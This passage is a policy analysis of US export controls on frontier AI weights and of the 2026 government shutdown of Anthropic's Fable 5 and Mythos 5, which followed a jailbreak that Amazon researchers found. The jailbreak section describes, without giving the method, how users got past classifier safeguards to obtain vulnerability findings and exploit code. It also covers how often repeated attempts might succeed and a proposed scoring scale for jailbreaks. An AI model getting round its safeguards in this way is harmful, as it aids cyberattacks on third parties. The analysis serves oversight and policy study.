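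The legal explanation for this is that export law regulates transfers. A developer that keeps weights on its own American network exports nothing unless it releases them to a foreign person who is not covered by the exemption for permanent staff. BIS could still have made good security in the United States a condition of sending copies abroad, but it did not explain why it chose not to.

### RAND's five security levels

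BIS listed measures but did not say which attackers they should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, had instead defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a developer could withstand.

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation states. Nevo and colleagues estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker and proposed preliminary benchmarks for each security level.

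A system at SL1 can at best defend itself against amateurs, according to the speaker in *Security*. SL3 is meant to defend against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is meant for a developer that is a priority target of a nation state's cyber forces. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes SL5 attackers as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

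None of the three paragraphs refers to these levels. A facility that complied fully might have reached about SL3, judging by the attackers each measure would hinder. The insider-threat programme, the vetting and the limits on interfaces address the people SL3 is meant to stop. Some physical measures come from standards for classified work and may go further. But FedRAMP High is a baseline for unclassified government systems, and an attacker who knows of unpublished flaws can get past controls that have passed an audit. There is little reason to think these measures would have reached SL5.

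That is a weakness in a rule intended to keep weights out of China. Chinese intelligence services are presumably among the attackers that the higher security levels are meant to defend against, and a leading American model would be an obvious priority for them.

BIS had a practical reason not to require RAND's higher security levels, however. It could cite NIST 800-53 and FedRAMP High because both already existed and accredited firms could assess compliance with them. The benchmarks for RAND's levels were still preliminary in January 2025, and the first revision of a standard for SL5 came out more than a year later. If BIS had required SL5 at once, exporters would have had no agreed way to show that they met it, and the requirement might have amounted to a ban on storing controlled weights abroad. The cost of reaching the higher levels would also have burdened small developers most.

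*SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds detail to the highest level of RAND's scale. Its premise is that AI data centres need security standards written for their particular use, that let researchers work productively and that can be updated. The January 2025 conditions, by contrast, came largely from general government standards and advice.

RAND has since extended the approach from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack these insights and proposes five "insight security levels", each building on the one below. RAND presents the framework as a way to assess protection, not as a set of requirements.

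The new report shows a limit of paragraph 14, which gave proprietary training techniques the same high rating as weights. RAND points out that knowledge of these techniques is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on. Securing a data centre protects the files inside it but doesn't stop a researcher who understands a technique from explaining it elsewhere.

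### What BIS would have known about an export

For an export under the exception, the main evidence was the exporter's own check of the end user's security, so a developer sending weights to its own data centre would be checking itself. BIS expected exporters to "ensure" that the end user had the required measures, but it did not prescribe a form or questionnaire or require exporters to send their findings to the government.

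BIS required more for chip exports than for exports of model weights. Before the first shipment of chips under the same exception, the buyer had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies based outside the listed destinations. For large orders, the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS. This requirement covered only chips and related hardware, so BIS could have known which companies in Germany had bought many advanced chips without knowing which held the weights of a frontier model.

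BIS could have found out after an export whether the facility had the required security measures, because it added records for License Exception AIA to the documents that exporters must keep and produce on request. Sending weights to a facility without those measures would also have been an unlicensed export, and the risk of a penalty would have encouraged exporters to take care. But BIS would have needed a reason to request the records, and by the time it found a problem, the weights would already have been in the deficient facility.

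Officials would have reviewed a licence application before the export took place. BIS said they would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security requirements "agreed to by the recipient". It did not specify how an applicant should document that security. The rule added instructions for chip applications, which had to include a purchase order and the total computing power requested, but it added none for applications to export weights.

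An applicant would probably have started with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, since they were the only measures BIS had set specifically for holders of weights. A recipient outside the listed destinations would have wanted to add evidence about its owners and customers. Officials could have compared all this with intelligence reports or ordered a pre-licence check, but the rule did not specify how much would be enough.

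The default licence terms also provided for closer supervision of chips than of weights. BIS generally limited licences for advanced chips to one year but did not apply that limit to weights, so a licence for weights would have lasted the usual four years unless officials chose a shorter period. A data centre's staff, software and owners can change a great deal in four years. Officials could have dealt with this by making regular security reports a condition of the licence.

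### Opinions on capability

Technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would have addressed whether a closed model was less capable than the best published one, and therefore exempt from control. They would not have assessed security, so a developer with a favourable opinion would have needed no licence under ECCN 4E091, however poor its security.

In the preamble, BIS said the exemption covered models that the two bodies had determined to be less powerful. But the regulation made their opinions optional, so no exporter had to obtain an independent evaluation of its model.

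The opinions would also have provided little information about particular dangers. The test relied on an aggregate of benchmarks, which can show that a model is generally better at mathematics, programming and answering questions without revealing an unusual ability to help with a cyberattack. BIS had justified the control by citing weapons and cyber operations, but it did not require evidence about either to decide whether a model was exempt.

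### The validated end-user file

The rule required the most detailed security information from applicants to the Data Center Validated End User programme. BIS had created the programme in October 2024 to approve trusted data centres in advance, so that suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment of chips. The programme did not authorise shipments of weights, but it shows what BIS asked for when it wanted to investigate a company thoroughly.

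The AI Diffusion Rule divided the programme into universal and national status. Companies based in a listed destination could apply for universal status, which covered data centres in most of the world. National status covered one country at a time and was open to companies based elsewhere, except in Macau and Country Group D:5. The owner of the chips applied for either status. Any other company that operated the chips needed its own authorisation, and other firms involved in running the data centre had to certify or give assurances about the parts they controlled.

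Supplement No. 8 required applicants to describe any business with governments or military organisations in Macau or D:5 countries, their plan to keep certain Chinese equipment out of the supply chain, and their export-control training. Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it, and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a long delay could show that someone had moved the chips.

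Under the standards in Supplement No. 10, an applicant needed either a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards at large data centres or a credible plan to do so. This requirement was the closest thing in the rule to a review of a company's overall security. A laboratory that had suffered repeated thefts at home might have struggled to show a good record, but a credible plan could have been enough.

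The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence users, and BIS counted joint research as a tie. They had to report investments and debts involving companies based in Macau or D:5 countries, except some very small holdings in companies traded on stock exchanges in the listed destinations. Officials would assess foreign control using the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. They would also consider the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners, and any history of unauthorised technology transfer.

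License Exception AIA did not require a company to pass any of the ownership tests to hold weights. It used the location of the company's headquarters instead, so a company headquartered in Britain could have held controlled weights even if a Chinese investor owned a substantial minority of its shares. The same company would have had to disclose that investment to become a validated end user for chips.

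BIS and its partner departments would review the application. For universal status, BIS planned to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application and promised not to impose requirements beyond those in Supplement No. 10. National status could involve extra conditions that depended on the location, as well as assurances from the host government. The rule was inconsistent about whether these assurances were optional. Under Section 748.15, the United States "may" seek them, but Supplement No. 10 made national status available only if the two governments had an arrangement.

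After approval, the data centre had to report its chips twice a year, keep records for five years, and tell BIS if it stopped meeting any requirement. BIS could audit the records and facilities, including by visiting the site. If the company failed to cooperate, BIS could revoke its status and might then also refuse it export licences.

### Self-certification and independent checks

The exception for weights included one independent check. Paragraph 14 required a third-party assessor to attest each year that the data centre met the NIST controls. The assessor had to be accredited by the US government's FedRAMP office and to have certified at least one cloud provider at the High level. BIS required the holder to make the attestation available but did not require it to file a copy.

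The assessor's attestation was a meaningful safeguard, particularly when a developer was exporting to itself. An experienced assessor can notice problems that the operator has overlooked, and it risks its accreditation by approving an insecure facility. But the operator would ordinarily choose and pay the assessor. The attestation also covered only the NIST controls, so BIS did not require the assessor to examine the limits on interfaces in paragraph 15 or the employment checks in paragraph 18, the measures most directly concerned with someone copying the weights.

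The table separates what a company could assert about itself from what someone else would have checked.

| Point at issue | Who supplied the evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a facility met the NIST controls in paragraph 14 | Holder of the weights | Annual attestation by an accredited assessor |
| Whether it met the rest of paragraph 14 and paragraphs 15 and 18 | Holder of the weights | None specified under License Exception AIA |
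| Whether an export qualified for the exception | Exporter | None before export; BIS could request records later |
| Whether the recipient in a licence application was secure | Applicant and recipient | Government review, possibly with a pre-licence check |
| Whether a data centre could become a validated end user | Applicant and its partners | Interagency review, then audits and possible site visits |
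| Whether a closed model was weak enough to be exempt | Exporter | A government opinion or BIS classification, if the exporter used one |

The rule required more checking for bulk chip exports than for some transfers of model weights. A validated end user faced government review before it received chips in bulk, and audits afterwards, but a company based in a listed destination could receive a complete frontier model on the basis of the exporter's judgement and one annual attestation. BIS had argued that a single diversion of weights could do extreme and lasting harm, which would seem to justify at least as much checking for weights as for chips.

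BIS wanted American companies to keep their lead and regarded the listed destinations as low-risk, so it could have argued that more checking would slow companies that needed copies of the weights abroad to serve their customers. But it could still have required exporters to notify it of each foreign facility that held controlled weights, which would have given it a list of places to inspect with little burden on anyone.

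### A year's delay

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS delayed paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which contained the security measures, until 15 January 2026. It did not explain how the exception for weights would work in the eight months between. The most natural reading is that a company could have used the exception during that time without the security measures.

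The delay gave operators time to strengthen buildings, vet staff and hire assessors, which a data centre could hardly have done in four months. It also meant that the weights could have arrived before the security measures were in place. BIS required applicants for validated status to certify that they would follow the three paragraphs by the January deadline, but it did not require the same commitment from companies that received weights under the exception.

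The government never enforced the rule, so no exporter had to meet its security requirements, even after the deadline. No licence decisions under ECCN 4E091 exist to show whether officials would have accepted a facility that met most of the measures, or how much a company in Brazil or India would have benefited from good security.

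## The June 2026 licence order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the government's first working export restriction on a frontier model by sending Anthropic an is-informed letter. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide that night. Lutnick lifted the requirement for some users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and for everyone on 30 June. The government did not release the first letter when it sent it, so the public learned its wording from reporters who had seen copies.

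### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the group grew from 12 American companies to about 50. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more.

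Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. But the episode damaged trust, according to a Washington Post report they cite, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

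Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that could help with a cyberattack. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out.

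The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the testing totalled thousands of hours. No tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting past the safeguards that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

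### The demand and the letter

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak within days and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

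An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not meet the deadline. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026),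 a Reuters report. But he did not describe the jailbreak or any other fact behind that fear. Lawyers dispute whether the powers he cited cover models that stay on their developer's servers.

Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but the passages reporters quoted contain no presumption of approval or denial, so a developer could not have told from them how strong an application needed to be. This mattered little in the end, because Lutnick lifted the restriction through an exemption and then a withdrawal, and no report describes him granting a licence.

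### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving American users, but it treated access by a Canadian in Chicago, for example, as an export. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. It would have had to check the nationality of a very large number of customers within hours, so it shut the models down for everyone.

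Officials apparently wanted the models taken offline. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night when he realised that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, a perfect nationality check would have complied with the letter but not achieved what Lutnick wanted. The export restriction worked as a product recall, so it also kept the models from American criminals, whom export law is not meant to address.

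The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The January 2025 rule had exempted permanent staff, because BIS was then willing to rely on a trusted employer to control them. Lutnick was initially unwilling to do so. A French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office could have handled controlled weights under the 2025 rule, but under the letter she needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question.

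This part of the order could have slowed the repair. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a control covering foreign employees might keep a model from some of the researchers needed to fix it. He argued that the control, if it had lasted, would also have made recruiting abroad very difficult for American laboratories.

### What the jailbreak gave its users

Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials, so the fullest public description of its findings comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 12 June Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

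Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

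Officials described something much more serious. They believed the method had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, since an attacker could have got them from a weaker model. It is weaker evidence about what else the same method might have produced. Finding that out would have required testing the method on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic asserted that the method exposed no such abilities, but it described no such test and had an obvious interest in the answer. The US official told Axios that the government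 had run its own tests, but the published accounts don't include the design or results of those tests.

Some outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that network defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that other leading models had the same problem.

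The government may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports this account from a person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not identify the group or establish how officials had learned of it, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

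This second reason would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, and their finding had little bearing on Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic offered to vetted partners with fewer safeguards. But if officials doubted the vetting, they had a reason to stop both.

### What the two sides say happened

People on each side gave reporters incompatible accounts of the days around the order. The table compares these accounts, as reported by Axios, Albergotti and Fox Business.

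| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the release | Officials made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI | Anthropic notified the government several times, and it did not object |
| Contact on 12 June | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | The government gave a 90-minute deadline and no details |
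| Anthropic's response | Amodei dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it | The company never refused to fix anything |

Both accounts of 12 June could be partly true. Amodei did argue that the jailbreak was minor, and an official who wanted the model taken down within 90 minutes might easily have heard that as a refusal. The reports don't establish how much the government told Anthropic before the deadline or whether Anthropic offered a fix.

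### The missing threshold

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. This was the closest thing to a threshold in the public record, but the official named no benchmark, score or task that would put a model at that level. Developers could calculate whether the January 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations applied to them, although it was a crude measure of danger.

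In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked for the standards and evidence behind the order. They asked who had tested the models, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated all of them against the same standard. They also asked what criteria would lead Lutnick to end the restriction and who would decide. They wanted a reply by 26 June.

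Even Anthropic, which was negotiating with the government daily, apparently did not learn of a general standard. When the dispute ended, it wrote that governments had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

### A failure that weight security could not prevent

None of the accounts suggests that anyone stole the models' weights. Amazon's researchers used Fable 5 as customers, by typing requests and reading answers. The officials complained that the safeguards did not stop a user from getting dangerous help.

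A developer could have met every security condition in the January 2025 rule, or even RAND's SL5, and still have received this letter, because those measures protect model weights, which people did not need in order to use Fable 5.

The suspected Chinese access to Mythos also had to do with customers. If a partner with links to China was using the model, Anthropic needed better checks on its partners, and such checks are access safeguards too. Albergotti mentions one risk closer to theft, that China might copy a model's abilities by using its answers, a technique called distillation. The 2025 rule would have required holders of weights to secure their APIs against something similar. But distillation also works through ordinary access, so a developer has to catch it by watching how customers use the model.

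Lutnick nevertheless described the danger as "diversion", a word BIS had used in 2025 mainly for stolen or resold items. For a hosted model, it must mean that a foreign intelligence service might use the model through an account. A developer that answered the letter with an audit of its data centre would not have addressed that risk.

### The exemption of 26 June

In a second letter to Anthropic two weeks after the first, Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" with the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He said he had considered the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the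 right to change the list at any time.

The list contained more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Glasswing's foreign partners still needed licences. A bank in London that had used an earlier Mythos model to repair its software could not use Mythos 5, even if it had better security than an American bank on the list.

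Neither the quoted passages of the letter nor Anthropic's statements specify the "appropriate safeguards". They are very unlikely to have been mainly in the model, since Mythos 5 was the version with fewer restrictions. Lutnick was probably relying on who the users were, much as the AI Diffusion Rule relied on who received weights. But he chose organisations individually rather than by where they were headquartered, as the rule had done, and outsiders could not see how he chose them.

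He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. As a result, for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the less restricted model without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version that the company had made safer for the public. Even if officials trusted the engineer more than the public, which would explain the access to the less restricted model, they had no reason to keep the engineer away from Fable 5, especially while Anthropic was trying to repair it.

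### The return of Fable 5

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again around the world on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

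Blocking 99 percent of attempts may not stop a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a user who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic could notice someone who kept trying. Anthropic also said that the answers in the remaining 1 percent of cases were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure covers only one technique and does not measure how Fable 5 would respond to a different one.

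The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, according to the US official quoted by Axios. Anthropic made more changes, and the heads of various agencies then gradually approved the result.

Anthropic described CAISI's opinion more favourably, writing that its researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible, because testers can consider safeguards strong and still want a particular weakness fixed. If Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led to the shutdown.

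Herrera and Nolan reported that officials at first insisted on safeguards that users could not bypass, although many security experts said that no developer knew how to build them. Lutnick lifted the controls even though Anthropic repeated that day that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. He must have accepted some lower standard, perhaps that Anthropic had fixed the reported vulnerability and could be trusted to deal with the next one.

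Lutnick's conditions fit that reading. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. These commitments concern Anthropic's conduct and do not require a model to pass a test. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. He publicly attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of diversion risk and two weeks of work with the company, but Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

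Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. A large laboratory can offer these things more easily than a small one. These promises may have mattered as much as the classifier, since officials had complained about Anthropic's attitude as much as about its model.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

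With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting the kind of standard that had been missing. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

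Such a scale would not have ended the argument over Amazon's jailbreak at once. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak scores low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Officials believed it had unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, so they would have scored it high on the first two. Moussouris's description suggests that ordinary questions were enough, which would mean a high score for ease of discovery even if the results were harmless. Anthropic's proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores or what total should lead a government to act.

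The scale would still have helped by directing both sides to facts they could test. They could have tried Amazon's method on a set of difficult hacking tasks and compared the results with those of other models. Publishing the comparison would have shown whether Fable 5 was a special case.

### What became of Mythos 5

After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone abroad, and on 1 July it announced that access to both models was restored. Mythos 5, however, was not released generally. Anthropic had already restored it to the approved American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. Axios reported on 3 July that it remained unclear when and how Anthropic's models would reach allied countries. This presumably referred to Mythos 5, since Fable 5 was by then available globally.

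Anthropic's legal position had therefore changed more than its practical one. No rule required the company to seek agreement before adding a foreign partner, but it had good reason to do so because Lutnick could send another letter at any time.

### Urgency and arbitrariness

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. It had a warning from Amazon, which knew the technology well and, as an investor in Anthropic, had a financial reason to play down the problem. Fable 5 was already available to the public. If the jailbreak did give users access to the abilities of Mythos, attackers could have used it to find flaws in banks or power grids while officials were arranging tests. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, accepted that the risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models had a factual basis in the public record, although it called the order's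 worldwide reach unprecedented.

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports another official's argument that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. On this view, even a temporary delay was valuable because it gave defenders time to repair their systems.

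A writer for Transformer accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this decision "entirely arbitrary". The government had followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and it had acted after customers were already using the model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* added that officials had not explained why they singled out Anthropic. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

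The government's poor relations with Anthropic made the lack of explanation worse. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that the quarrel had influenced the order, but Rozenshtein recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government could check whether a company on better terms with it would have received the same letter.

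The argument for acting quickly supports a short shutdown better than one of almost three weeks. On the first night officials had an alarming report and little time to test it, and a model can go back online if the report proves wrong. The longer the shutdown lasted, the more the government could have learned and explained. It could have published a summary of its tests without revealing the jailbreak, and told other developers what would lead it to send them a similar letter. In the passages that reporters quoted on 30 June, Lutnick did not say whether the government had finished strengthening its defences.

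## OpenAI's staged release and the voluntary review of new models

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of models. The most capable, Sol, had hacking abilities close to those of an earlier Mythos model. The government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers, and the company agreed. The government did not send OpenAI an is-informed letter. The White House called the arrangement voluntary and pointed to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

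### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that is unusually good at helping design a pathogen could fall below the threshold.

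The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry wanted 14.

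The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, not to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access, so a participating developer could wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to the public.

The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections only as conditions on the government's access to the model. It sets no standard for how well the developer protects its weights the rest of the time, or for how well its filters stop misuse.

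Large laboratories were already letting the government test their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements giving CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The order added a classified threshold, a review period and a government role in choosing the first customers.

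### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group first at the government's request, The Information reported. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

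The preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities and, at the government's request, was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". There were to be 20 partners, and Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). If the memo was accurate, officials were deciding which customers got access rather than just being told who they were, much as Lutnick did that same day with his list of approved Mythos 5 users.

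OpenAI published some of its evidence about Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and built components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "Critical" level for hacking set by its safety policy.

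OpenAI's safeguards included refusals trained into the model, classifiers that could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and checks on suspicious accounts. It had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. These are all access safeguards, and the announcement described no measures against theft of the weights.

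OpenAI attributed the staged release to the government's request and to its own uncertainty, since no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model. But it wrote that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, network defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI would probably have moved faster if officials had not asked it to wait.

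CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release all three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

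### Comparison with a licence

The table compares an export licence with the review in the June order and with what happened to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released before the framework existed.

| | Export licence | Review under the June order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, with Defense, State and Energy | NSA director on whether the model is covered; developer on release | Formally OpenAI, after a White House request |
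| Evidence | The item, its end use, the parties and any intelligence | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | OpenAI's preview and CAISI's tests |
| Time limit | 90 days, with pauses | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None published; 13 days from preview to public release |
| Reasons for an unfavourable decision | Letter giving the legal basis | None required | None published |
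| Appeal | Within 45 days of a final denial | None provided | None provided |

The review of GPT-5.6 was much quicker than many licence applications, but a licence applicant has procedural rights that a developer that volunteers for review lacks. The June order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA about its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision. According to the White House, the developer can release the model anyway and so has no need to challenge it. But if a company waits until officials are satisfied, its release depends on a decision that those officials deny making.

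### Could OpenAI have refused?

The June order would not have penalised OpenAI for refusing. The White House official told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing of AI releases, but the text only rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for a licensing requirement. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Lutnick claimed such a power when he restricted Anthropic's models. If OpenAI had declined the request, it could still have received an is-informed letter the same evening.

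No published account describes an official threatening OpenAI with a letter. Officials had little need to make such a threat, because Fable 5 had been offline for 12 days when Altman spoke to his staff. He told them that a staged release was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, which suggests that he expected refusal to delay the release more than cooperation would. A source familiar with the later framework said that it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

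Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that the emerging system was a "de facto licensing regime." The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) more cautiously called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it sets up an extensive process for reviewing models before release.

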